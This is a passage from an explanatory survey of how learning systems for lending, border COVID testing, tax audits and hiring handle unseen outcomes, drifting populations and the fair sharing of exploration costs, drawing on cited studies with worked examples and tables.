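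If the lender saw every outcome, it would choose θ = 0, because any higher value improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for everyone, so everyone gets a loan. A lender that starts with any θ above zero accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so a higher θ always fits the records better, and retraining moves θ to B, as far from the stable model as the range allows. With B at 5, the model then gives 90% of applicants less than a 1% chance of repaying, although they all would repay.

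The population in this example does not react to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure. The example is contrived because the model cannot represent that everyone repays, so it shows how large the error can be but not its usual size.

Their remedy is to train on a worst case for refused people. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if a refused person would repay, ℓ₀ the loss if that person would default, and h = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the chance of repayment is p, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + p·h. The lender does not know p, but it may know that p is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The expected loss is then highest at one of the two limits. To keep the training well behaved, Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth formula that is always above this maximum:

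ℓ₀ + log(e^(l·h) + e^(u·h)).

For accepted people, the lender uses the actual outcome.

Suppose the model gives a refused applicant a 20% chance of repaying, and the limits are 10% and 30%. The formula then moves the model in the same direction as it would for an applicant with a known chance of about 21%. For anyone the model rates below 50%, this implied chance is above the midpoint of the limits, so the method slightly favours refused people.

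The limits on a refused person's chance of repayment come from accepted people with similar data. If the chance can change by at most L = 0.15 per unit of distance between two people's data, and an accepted person at distance 1 has a 60% chance of repaying, then the refused person's chance is between 45% and 75%. The more kinds of people the lender has ever accepted, the narrower the limits.

For a standard logistic model, the gap κ between one robust update and one update with every outcome satisfies

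κ ≤ (R/γ) · E[(1 − A)(u − l)],

where A is 1 for accepted people and R is the largest possible size of an applicant's data vector. If the lender refuses half its applicants and the limits for them are 10 points apart, the expectation is 0.05. In the long run, the lender's model stays within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the stable model. That is 2κ if εβ/γ is 0.5 and 10κ if it is 0.9, so a population that reacts strongly magnifies the effect of missing data. The theorem does not show that the model ever stops moving.

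### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender that had 100,000 applicants per round and retrained its model 400 times. The applicants' credit scores, from 0 to 100, followed American data, and 12% of applicants were Black. A score changed by 50 · (ρ − 0.5) · q points, where ρ is the applicant's true chance of repaying and q is the predicted chance. For example, an applicant with a 70% true chance and an 80% predicted chance gained eight points. The lender also incurred a penalty if the two groups' average predicted chances differed.

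By the end, the limits for refused people were about eight points apart. The robust method came closer to the stable model than any alternative, including training only on accepted people. Its results depended on the value it used for L, and the true value was 0.15.

| Value used for L | Final distance from the stable model |
|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 |
| 0.15 | 0.212 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 |
| 0.287, estimated from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants | 0.363 |

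Average loss was 0.336 for the first three values and only 0.001 higher for the estimate. Setting the value too low brought the model closer to the stable one here, but it voids the guarantee because the true chances may fall outside the limits. Distance from the stable model is an imperfect guide to how well a lender does. In versions where scores reacted more strongly, an older method for missing labels matched the loss of a lender that saw every outcome, even though it ended further from the stable model.

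The guarantee may not apply to this simulation. It requires εβ/γ to be below 1, and the only curvature (γ) the lender can rely on comes from a penalty on large parameters with a weight of 0.01. With γ that small, even a weak reaction would violate the condition.

The lender also cannot learn L from accepted people alone, because two populations can match among the people it has accepted and differ among everyone else. The estimate in the table required 2,000 random loans, so the method still depends on exploration or an expert's judgement.

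### Waiting for a policy to take effect

Retraining assumes that the population has finished reacting before the lender measures it, but reactions can take time. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, consider a decision-maker that divides its resources among K groups, where each group's average reward depends on how the decision-maker treated it in the past. They summarise that history by

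fₜ = Σₛ pₛ · m^(t−s) / Σₛ m^(t−s),

where pₛ is the chance that the group was chosen in round s, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how long past treatment matters.

Suppose a group's repayment rate is 60% plus 20 points times f, m is 0.9 and each round is a month. A lender that has long accepted 20% of the group sees a rate of 64%, which is too low for a profit. If it starts accepting everyone, the rate after s months is 80 − 16 · 0.9ˢ per cent. The rate passes the break-even point of 70% in the fifth month, and the lender recovers its early losses in the ninth. Its profit then approaches 10 units a month on 100 loans. A lender that gave up after three months would see only losses and conclude that lending to the group is unprofitable.

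Tang and colleagues show that standard bandit algorithms fail in such settings, with regret that grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm works in phases and keeps the same policy throughout each one. It ignores rewards from the first part of each phase, while the effects of the previous policy fade, and learns only from the rest. With m at 0.9, the old policy's influence falls below 10% after 22 rounds and below 1% after 44.

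Regret grows as K · T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth. With K = 2 groups and T = 10,000 rounds, this is about 930, ignoring constants. In simulations, the algorithm had lower regret than discounted and sliding-window UCB, which adapt to drift from outside causes by discounting or dropping old outcomes. Tang and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy, and a policy that changes over time might do better.

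### Two kinds of drift, opposite advice

The phases work only if the link between past treatment and rewards stays fixed. Outside drift changes that link, so the system needs to use short windows and react quickly, but it also needs to wait long enough to see delayed effects.

The lender in the last example can illustrate the conflict. It wants to know the full effect of accepting everyone, which is 16 points. If it compares repayment before the change with repayment s months later, it misses the part of the effect that has yet to appear, 16 · 0.9ˢ points. If outside drift can move the rate by a point a month, it can also mistake up to s points of drift for an effect of its policy. The two errors together can reach

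16 · 0.9ˢ + s.

The best time to measure is after five months, but the error can still be 14 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. If drift were a tenth as fast, the best time would be after about 27 months, and the error would be at most 3.6 points. These figures leave out random noise, which would increase both errors.

When the lender starts accepting everyone, the group's repayment rate rises by up to 16 points, and a change detector could wrongly report this as a change in the world. An algorithm that restarts after every alarm would then discard its data and test other policies, each of which would change the rate again.

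### Can data tell the two apart?

A single series of past outcomes usually cannot show whether a lender's decisions changed the population. If repayment falls after the lender tightens its rules, the tightening may have caused the fall, or a recession may have begun at the same time.

The lender can learn more by using different policies at the same time, for example by accepting more people in half of its towns and keeping its old policy in the rest. A recession that affects all the towns equally doesn't affect the comparison, and the remaining difference comes from the policy. Detecting a ten-point difference at three standard errors takes about 290 outcomes from each half. If the lender makes 25 loans a month to minority borrowers in each half, collecting those outcomes takes nearly a year, and the policy may need longer than that to take full effect. The lender also has to compare similar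 borrowers, because a more generous policy brings in weaker applicants even if it changes nobody.

Randomising between individual applicants is easier, but it can only show how a loan affects the person who receives it. Tang and colleagues describe effects where repayment depends on how the lender treats the whole group. Comparing accepted and refused applicants cannot reveal these effects, because both share the same history of treatment as a group. To detect them, the lender would have to vary its policy between whole communities, and people who move or borrow across community boundaries would make the effects harder to measure.

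To compare towns on applicants it would normally refuse, the lender also needs a constant exploration floor. If the same share of each type of applicant gets a random loan every month, a change in how that type repays cannot come from a change in whom the lender selects, but it could still come from outside events or the lender's past decisions.

Even a rough estimate of how much drift comes from outside factors and how much from the model would be useful. In Lee and Zrnic's formula, outside factors determine a share αₜ of the population and only the rest reacts to the model, so ε is multiplied by 1 − αₜ. If εβ/γ is 1.2 without outside influence, retraining might never settle. If outside factors determine a quarter of the population, εβ/γ falls to 0.9, and retraining can follow the stable model as conditions move it. A lender that wrongly blamed all drift on outside events would keep retraining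 in both cases, and in the first, each retraining could move its model further from a stable one.

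## What have deployments and historical records shown?

Most of the evidence comes from proofs and simulated populations. Researchers have also tested exploration algorithms on real travellers, taxpayers and job applicants. At the Greek border, the algorithm's choices took effect immediately. For tax audits and hiring, researchers mainly replayed old records to work out what an algorithm would have achieved.

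### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could not test every arriving traveller for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta worked with the Greek government to build Eva, a system for choosing whom to test, which they describe in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*. Eva had to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible and reliably estimate how common infection was. The authorities learned whether travellers were infected only if they tested them, so this is the selective labels problem with "test" in place of "grant". Eva's decisions could hardly affect infection rates abroad, so nearly all the drift in those rates came from outside the system, as most bandit methods for changing conditions assume.

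Eva used each traveller's country, region, age and gender. According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), it also directed tests to travellers it had little data on, to prevent blind spots. Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, in *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border*, describes the algorithm as a nonstationary batched contextual bandit, meaning that it allows for changing infection rates and allocates a group of tests before any of their results come back.

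A hypothetical example shows why little-known types of traveller need continued testing. If 2 in 1,000 travellers of some type are infected, 100 tests have an 82% chance of finding no infections. If the rate rises fivefold, to 1 in 100, that chance is still 37%. With 500 tests, it falls below 1%. A system that stopped testing a type after 100 negative results would therefore often miss an outbreak. When rates can change within days, last month's negative results are also weak evidence about today's arrivals.

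Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 arriving households a day, or roughly 7,100 (Medical Xpress, 2021). Exemplars in Global Health, a programme that studies public-health successes, reports estimates that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many during peak travel. Random testing of 17% of households would catch about 17% of infections, so, assuming accurate tests, Eva caught roughly 31% and more than two-thirds of infected travellers entered untested. Greece would have had to test about 13,000 households a day at random to catch as many.

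Random testing is a weak baseline, because a government can target its tests using public statistics on the epidemic in each country. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as policies that used only those statistics. If both comparisons cover the same period, those policies would have found 28% to 48% more infected travellers than random testing, which is between a third and just over half of Eva's 85% gain.

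Both comparisons come from models of what other policies would have found, not from a trial in which some border posts tested at random. The models need an infection rate for every type of traveller, including the types that Eva seldom tested. Eva's exploratory tests supply those rates, so the comparisons are more credible than they would be if it had tested only high-risk types. But the rates for rare types are based on few test results.

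The gains are in efficiency, measured as the number of infections found with a given number of tests. They do not show whether infected travellers of different ages or nationalities were equally likely to be detected, as equality of opportunity would require here.

Live use on this scale is unusual. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, lists Eva's deployment at 40 points of entry to Greece as one of the few studies that solved large problems in practice. Most of the other studies it covers used simulations or tested their methods against past data.

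### Replaying nine years of tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people for two purposes. Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax from returns that look risky. Research audits examine a random sample, traditionally about 15,000 returns a year, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. One estimate was $441 billion.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, investigated whether a single algorithm could serve both purposes, using IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had audited every return in this data set, so the researchers knew what any selection of returns would have yielded.

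Each year, each method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. The pool held different taxpayers every year, and the mix of returns shifted. Results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could use only what the 2006 audits had found. All methods picked at random in the first two years. After each year's results came in, each method also had to estimate the population's average underpayment.

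Henderson and colleagues compared a greedy method, which audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, with epsilon-greedy, an optimistic method and their own adaptive bin sampling. The optimistic method predicts with many decision trees and adds a bonus where the trees disagree. Adaptive bin sampling works in three steps:

1. It sorts the returns into bins by predicted underpayment.
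2. It draws a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely to come up.
3. It draws a return at random from that bin.

(It can also reserve some audits for the returns with the very highest predictions.) Every return therefore has a known chance p of an audit, and the population estimate is

μ̂ = Σ (w · r / p) / Σ w.

Here r is the extra tax an audit finds, and w is the number of taxpayers nationwide the return represents. The top sum covers the audited returns, and the bottom sum covers the whole pool. Dividing by p makes the same correction as the 1/π₀ weights for loans.

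The table shows results for the best settings of each method. Bias is the average error of the population estimate, and spread is its standard deviation across 20 repeats on different subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax found over nine years | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
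| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy method found the most tax without deliberately exploring, but its lead over the other targeted methods is within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it still audited many kinds of taxpayer because returns varied, the pool changed each year and the model made mistakes, but they warn that a larger population might require deliberate exploration. The method also began with 1,200 random audits, whereas a lender whose early records exclude whole groups has no comparable starting sample.

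The greedy method was much worse at estimating the population, with a bias of 16.4%. On an estimate of $441 billion, that would be about $72 billion. Selecting a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias to 6.1%, with no clear loss of revenue.

Adaptive bin sampling removes the bias, but its estimates vary so much that its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31%, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for epsilon-greedy. Henderson and colleagues still argue that public agencies need a guarantee of unbiasedness. Averaging over many years would shrink the error of an unbiased method but would not remove a constant bias. Other settings of adaptive bin sampling reduced the spread to 24.5% but gave up $1 million of revenue over the nine years.

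### Who gets audited

With 600 audits a year, random selection would pick about 319 people who owed less than $200 extra, and the greedy method would pick about 219.

The methods that found more tax also audited people with higher incomes. The optimistic method favored people with high incomes the most. Those it audited had between $1.2 million and $5.8 million more in total income than those the greedy method chose, yet it found no more tax. Underpayments vary more among people with high incomes, so predictions for them are less certain however many audits the IRS carries out. The method's bonus cannot distinguish this variation from a lack of data. Where outcomes are simply more variable, the extra audits may do little to improve the system's predictions.

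The audit results are also incomplete, because examiners miss some of what people owe. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap*, the IRS's adjustment for undetected underpayment raised its estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion, and its estimate for all individuals by about 92%. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different problems than the usual research examiners did. If examiners miss more in one group than in another, an algorithm that learns from their findings will underestimate what that group owes, and further audits of the same kind will not correct the error.

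### A live redesign of the audit sample

The IRS has since changed how it chooses research audits. For tax year 2019, it selected 4,000 returns by its traditional method and another 4,000 with the help of AI models. The AI half consisted of two samples:

- **1,500 returns for learning.** The IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of underpayment, then drew at random within each group. Every return had some chance of selection.
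- **2,500 returns for yield.** From the rest, it chose returns likely to produce a large change in tax.

Like adaptive bin sampling, the design combines random selection at known probabilities with targeted selection, but it keeps the two parts separate. Exploration accounts for 37.5% of the audits. In 2020, during a pandemic backlog, the IRS kept only the exploratory sample.

The overall programme shrank at the same time, from 14,200 returns in 2015 to 4,000 in 2021. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, fell especially sharply, from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500 in the redesigned sample. Fewer claimants therefore face a research audit, but estimates about them become less precise. With a fifth of the data, the standard error is about 2.2 times as large, if the returns come from a comparable random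 sample.

GAO found that the IRS had stopped using the traditional method after 2019 without a plan for evaluating the new one. Officials said early data looked as intended and they would compare the samples once the 2019 audits were complete, in late 2024 or later. The IRS had updated the models in 2023, but its documents did not set out how and when to update them again. Evidence of drift from an exploratory sample improves the models only if the agency uses it to update them.

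That evidence also depends on having enough examiners. GAO (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and reported major staff cuts in 2025. If the cuts reduce the number of audits, the models will have fewer new outcomes to learn from.

### Choosing whom to interview

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested exploration algorithms on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and one interview in ten led to a hire. The company never used the algorithms, so the results show what they would have recommended.

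Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Both began with the same prediction of whether an applicant would join the company if interviewed. Both also updated after every 100 applications. The supervised algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predictions, while the exploring algorithm ranked them by

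predicted chance + 1.96 · √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where x is the applicant's data, x̄ is the average, and V records how much each trait varies in the training data. The bonus is largest for applicants who differ from the average in ways the company has rarely seen. Because V is a sum over past cases, it grows as data accumulate and the bonuses shrink.

The comparison MIT Sloan describes also included a supervised model that never updated. The 2025 version compares the exploring algorithm with the updating model, which is a harder test because that model can learn from the people it selects.

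Every method had to choose the same number of people as the recruiters did, 2,275 in total.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 58% | 29% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters | 9% | 57% | 34% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4% | 56% | 40% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24% | 43% | 33% | 38% | 27% |

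The supervised algorithm would have interviewed about 96 Black and Hispanic applicants, compared with 214 for the recruiters and 553 for the exploring algorithm. Li and colleagues did not instruct either algorithm to seek diversity. The exploring algorithm gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because they were less common in the data and partly because of other traits correlated with race or ethnicity.

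The shares above imply that recruiters interviewed 4% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 6% of everyone else. The supervised algorithm would have widened that gap, to 1.8% and 6.3%. The exploring algorithm would have reversed the gap and made it larger than the recruiters', selecting 10.4% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 5% of everyone else. It would therefore have given Black and Hispanic applicants more opportunities without achieving demographic parity. The formula does not aim for parity, and the result could differ at a company with other records.

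### Inferring what nobody saw

The company recorded the race, ethnicity and sex of its applicants, so the demographic shares need no inference. The shares hired must be inferred, because most of the people an algorithm favoured never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

Li and colleagues first examined applicants who had been interviewed. Recruiters' preferences among them had almost no relationship with later hiring, while both algorithms' scores predicted it. The researchers then compared the top half of interviewees as ranked by each method. The company hired 16.6% of those who were only in the exploring algorithm's top half and 6.3% of those who were only in the top half chosen by a model of the recruiters' choices. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may already have screened out the weakest applicants.

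The estimates in the table use inverse propensity weighting to cover all applicants. On average, each interviewee represents about 18 applicants, so a few unusual hires can change the estimates a lot. The method also assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. That assumption is plausible here, since recruiters never met applicants at this stage and the software reduced most résumés to standard fields.

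The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a test of that assumption. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If strict recruiters had been using hidden signs of quality, the applicants they passed should have done better in interviews than those passed by lenient recruiters, but they did not.

Li and colleagues also used the random assignment to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The evidence for exploration is weakest in this group. The company hired 8.5% of borderline applicants with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this 2.2-point difference is about 2.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The higher share of Black and Hispanic people among those with high scores (9.8%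 against 6.9%) could also easily be due to chance. For the supervised algorithm, the corresponding shares were 4.5% and 13.9%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Among borderline applicants, the evidence that the supervised algorithm does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that exploration helps.

The estimated gain in hiring also ignores the number of jobs. If 27% of the 2,275 interviews had led to a hire, the company would have hired about 614 people, about three times the 200 or so it hired in that period. It could not have hired that many people without creating more jobs. With the same number of vacancies, the algorithm might still save interviewers' time, because about 740 interviews would have been enough to fill them.

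Hiring also depends on the company's own judgment, so if managers are biased in interviews or job offers, both algorithms learn to predict that bias. Only 180 workers had usable performance ratings. Among them, people whom recruiters had been more likely to select were less likely to receive the top rating, and the exploring algorithm's scores had no clear relationship with ratings. This offers some reassurance that recruiters were not passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in favour of those who would be better workers, but the sample is small and highly selected.

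### Hiding race or setting a quota

Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%. The estimated share hired fell slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, while the white share fell from 33% to 23%. In the original version, being Asian was a common trait that lowered an applicant's exploration bonus. Once the algorithm could not use that trait, less common degrees and work histories made many Asian applicants look more unusual.

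Li and colleagues also gave the supervised algorithm a quota that made its selections roughly match the applicant pool. The estimated share of selected applicants who were hired fell from 32% to about 10%. They blame the quota's rigidity, since it applied to every 100 applications and so required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee each time, regardless of the candidates' strength. That cannot fully explain the drop, because Black and Hispanic people made up only about 19% of those selected. Even if none of them had been hired, the share would have been about 26%, provided that everyone else did as well as under the plain algorithm. The quota must therefore also have worsened the choice of other applicants, or the estimate is imprecise. A quota applied over a longer period might perform better.

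### When a group improves

Over the 16 months of real applications, Li and colleagues found no clear sign that either algorithm was learning. The Black and Hispanic share of the exploring algorithm's choices did not fall. The supervised algorithm's hiring rate seemed to decline until it was about equal to the exploring algorithm's, but the estimates were too noisy to confirm this.

Li and colleagues simulated a large change in which one group's chance of being hired after an interview rose steadily to 100% by the end of the period, while the other groups' chances stayed the same. To separate learning from changes in who applied, they had each algorithm score the same applicants at different dates.

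When the improving group was Black applicants, the exploring algorithm quickly selected more of them. At first it did so because of their bonuses, since its predictions for them were still modest. As successful hires accumulated, the predictions rose. For a while, bonuses for other people led the algorithm to choose fewer Black applicants than it would have on its predictions alone. By the end, it chose Black applicants almost exclusively.

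The supervised algorithm detected the improvement more slowly because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews. Its disadvantage was greatest when the improving group was one it had rarely selected before. The studies of perpetual underestimation kept each group's ability fixed, so they did not cover a group that improves after the system has largely stopped selecting it. In that case, exploration shortens the delay before the system detects the improvement.

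The simulated change, at more than five points a month, was much faster than most lenders or employers would face. The algorithm also keeps all its old data. Keeping old data made the standard rule in Garivier and Moulines's simulation slow to detect a decline. Li and colleagues did simulate groups whose quality fell, and the exploring algorithm sharply cut its selections from those groups once it began to detect the fall. They did not report a test in which a group first improved and then declined.

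### What each case measured

Only the Greek border system and the IRS's redesigned sample selected real people. Henderson and colleagues reconstructed their results from complete audit records, while Li and colleagues had to estimate most of the outcomes they needed.

The gains reported for Greece concern only efficiency. The audit study measured how selection varied by income and how often audits found almost nothing, and the hiring study measured interviews by race, ethnicity and gender. Neither study's main results include equality of opportunity. Researchers could measure it with the audit data, which show who underpaid whether or not an algorithm would have picked that person, by comparing the share of underpayers each method catches in each income group. In hiring, the same calculation would depend on estimates for the roughly 95% of applicants who got no interview.

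## Who bears the cost of exploring, and is it lawful?

When a lender is unsure about a group, it can harm the group's members by refusing people who would have repaid or by giving test loans to people who then default. More exploration reduces the first harm but increases the second.

The optimistic lender from the first section made 300 extra loans to minority applicants whose estimated chance of repaying was 65%. The table combines the payoffs from Kilbertus and colleagues (0.3 for a repaid loan, −0.7 for a default) with the credit-score changes from Liu and colleagues' example (up 75 points for repaying, down 150 for defaulting).

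| Result of the 300 loans | True repayment rate 65% | True repayment rate 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's profit | −15 | +15 |
| Borrowers who repay | 195 | 225 |
| Borrowers who default | 105 | 75 |
| Average change in credit score | −4 points | +19 points |

If the true rate is 75%, the lender gains, the group gains on average, and later applicants get loans they would otherwise have been refused. The 75 people who default still lose 150 points each. If the true rate is 65%, the lender loses 15 units and learns that it should stop. It can recover that loss from the profit on 50 repaid loans, but the 105 defaulters have no comparable way to offset theirs.

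Most theory on sharing the burden of exploration comes from settings such as medicine, where the patient who gets an inferior treatment bears the regret. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, assume that the decision-maker and the groups want the same thing. In lending, their interests may differ, since an applicant can welcome a loan that reduces the lender's profit. To apply these results to borrowers, a lender would have to measure regret by their outcomes rather than its own profit.

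### How one group affects what another pays

More data about other people can make decisions worse for a minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a service that directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, who make up 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either.

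An upper-confidence-bound rule favours the bridge with less data. When it serves everyone, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. When it serves only the minority, it sends them over the top one. If the top bridge is slightly better, the majority's presence harms the minority, whose regret grows as √T instead of staying constant. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence reduces the minority's regret by the same order.

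No algorithm can guarantee the better of the two results, because the bridges differ by only 1/√T, too little to detect reliably in T rounds. The harm is also small, because only one driver in 400 has a choice. The minority's total regret therefore cannot exceed about √T/400. Over a million rounds, that limit is 2.5 units, where one unit is the gap between the worst and best possible trip.

Baek and Farias reply that the example depends on shrinking the gap as the period gets longer. If the gap instead stays fixed, the rule eventually identifies the better bridge, and the majority can only help. Drift weakens this reply. A system that keeps only its last 10,000 outcomes can never reliably detect differences much smaller than a percentage point, so it may never reach the stage at which the harm disappears.

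Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm nearly vanishes when people's data are varied enough. In their model, each person's features include some random variation, and the same weights link features to rewards for everybody. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that looks best, then does almost as well for the minority as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm learned from everyone or from the minority alone. Ordinary decisions supply enough information that no one has to be given an option that looks worse just to gather data.

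This result doesn't easily apply to lending. Every trip over a bridge produces a travel time, but a lender doesn't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, however varied the applicants are. The result also assumes the same weights for every group, which excludes Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, where firms must learn separately how test scores relate to skill in each group.

### Leaving the exploring to others

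A decision-maker can avoid the losses from exploring by watching someone else explore. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares an agent that learns alone with a free rider that observes it. The lone agent's regret must grow at least as fast as log t over t rounds, but the free rider's regret stays below a constant if the agent it watches uses a standard upper-confidence-bound rule.

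The free rider does not need to see the rewards. A competent learner ends up choosing the best option most of the time, so the free rider can simply count that learner's choices. Free riding is harder when people differ, because the free rider then needs to know the others' features and rewards, and its own features must resemble a combination of theirs.

Banks can also free-ride on each other's exploration. If one bank makes the 300 test loans and a rival can see the repayments in credit records, the rival learns the group's repayment rate without making test loans of its own. It can then compete for the good customers the first bank paid to find. Each bank would therefore rather wait for another to go first, the same problem that led Komiyama and Noda to propose hiring subsidies.

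### Dividing the cost by bargaining

Groups can also free ride on each other within a single system. In Baek and Farias's simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, while group B can use options 1 and 3. The average rewards are 0 for option 1, 0.5 for option 2 and 0.7 for option 3. Option 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the system has to try it often enough to establish this.

Each trial of option 1 loses 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B, so the policy with the smallest total loss makes group A do all the testing. An upper-confidence-bound rule produces this division without anyone intending it. The optimistic score of option 1 rises slowly while nobody receives it. Once the score passes 0.5, the rule assigns option 1 to someone from group A, and the score falls again. It therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which the rule would assign option 1 to someone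 from group B.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally. Under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's has as much regret as it would have had alone, so it gains nothing from sharing data.

Their alternative borrows from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let Gain_g be the regret that group g saves compared with learning alone. The Nash solution maximises

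Σ_g log(Gain_g).

The logarithm makes a gain of zero infinitely bad, so no group is left with nothing. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No group could do better without another doing worse.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units in which a group's gains are measured does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the groups would not have chosen does not change it either.

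In the example, ruling out option 1 takes about 2/0.5² = 8 trials per unit of log T for group A, and 2/0.7² ≈ 4 for group B alone. The 8 trials are enough for both groups, and maximising the formula gives group B about a quarter of them. The table shows each group's long-run regret as a multiple of log T.

| Division of the testing | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
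| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Lowest regret for the worst-off group | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The Nash solution raises total regret by 10% in this calculation. In Baek and Farias's simulation of the same example over 3,000 rounds, the increase was 4.7%. In randomly generated problems, the Nash solution typically gave up 7% of the savings from sharing data with three groups and 1.5% with 50 groups. In problems designed to be difficult, it typically gave up between a third and a half.

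The last row of the table follows a different principle, evaluating a policy by the regret of the group that has the most. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) presents an algorithm for this goal. In each round, the algorithm chooses how to test the uncertain options as much as possible while limiting the regret this adds for each group. Its worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible over any number of rounds, whereas Baek and Farias's guarantees hold only in the long run.

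How much sharing data can reduce the worst-off group's regret depends on how many options the groups have in common. If four groups share ten options for 10,000 rounds, each group's regret is of order √(10 × 10,000/4), or 158. If they have no options in common, sharing data doesn't help, and each group's regret is of order 316.

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used the records of 5,700 patients, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error, and calculated how much regret each of three racial groups would bear while a system learned to choose between low, medium and high doses.

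| Division of the testing | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Nash solution | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C saved only 7.6 while group B saved 69.2. The Nash solution more than tripled group C's saving while increasing total regret by 1%. These are long-run figures from a fitted model, not results from treating patients.

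The system can divide the burden this way only if it uses each person's group membership to make decisions. Two patients with the same medical data but different races could have different chances of receiving an experimental dose. The same method in lending or hiring would base decisions directly on race, which is what discrimination law most clearly restricts.

### When exploration never ends

All these results assume that reward distributions don't change. The total reward lost to testing then grows only with log T, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero, and an unfair division of that loss matters less over time.

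Drift can greatly increase group A's regret, as a rough calculation shows. Over 100,000 rounds in a fixed world, the policy with the lowest total regret gives group A a regret of about 4 × log(100,000) = 46. Now suppose that conditions change every 1,000 rounds, so that the system has to start again, but group A always has the poorer best option. Its regret is then about 100 × 4 × log(1,000) = 2,760, or 60 times as much, and group B still has almost none. Under the Nash solution, regret would be about 2,060 for group A and 990 for group B. If drift sometimes reversed the groups' positions, the burden would move between them, but a person who applied only once would not benefit.

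A lender that explores permanently also has to choose between giving both groups the same chance of a test loan and learning about both equally fast. In the first section's example, everyone below the threshold had a 5% chance of a test loan, and the lender saw nine outcomes from majority applicants for every one from a minority applicant. To learn equally fast, it would have to raise that chance to 45% for minority applicants. The table uses an assumed repayment rate of 65% for the applicants in each group.

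| Per 100 applicants below the threshold | Majority, 5% chance | Minority, 45% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Get a loan and repay it | 3 | 29 |
| Get a loan and default | 2 | 16 |
| Get no loan | 95 | 55 |

Minority applicants get more of the opportunities and suffer more of the harm. If conditions were stable, the lender could end this difference once it had enough data. Under drift, its data keeps going out of date, so each year's test borrowers mostly help people who apply soon after them.

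### Is exploring by uncertainty a preference by group?

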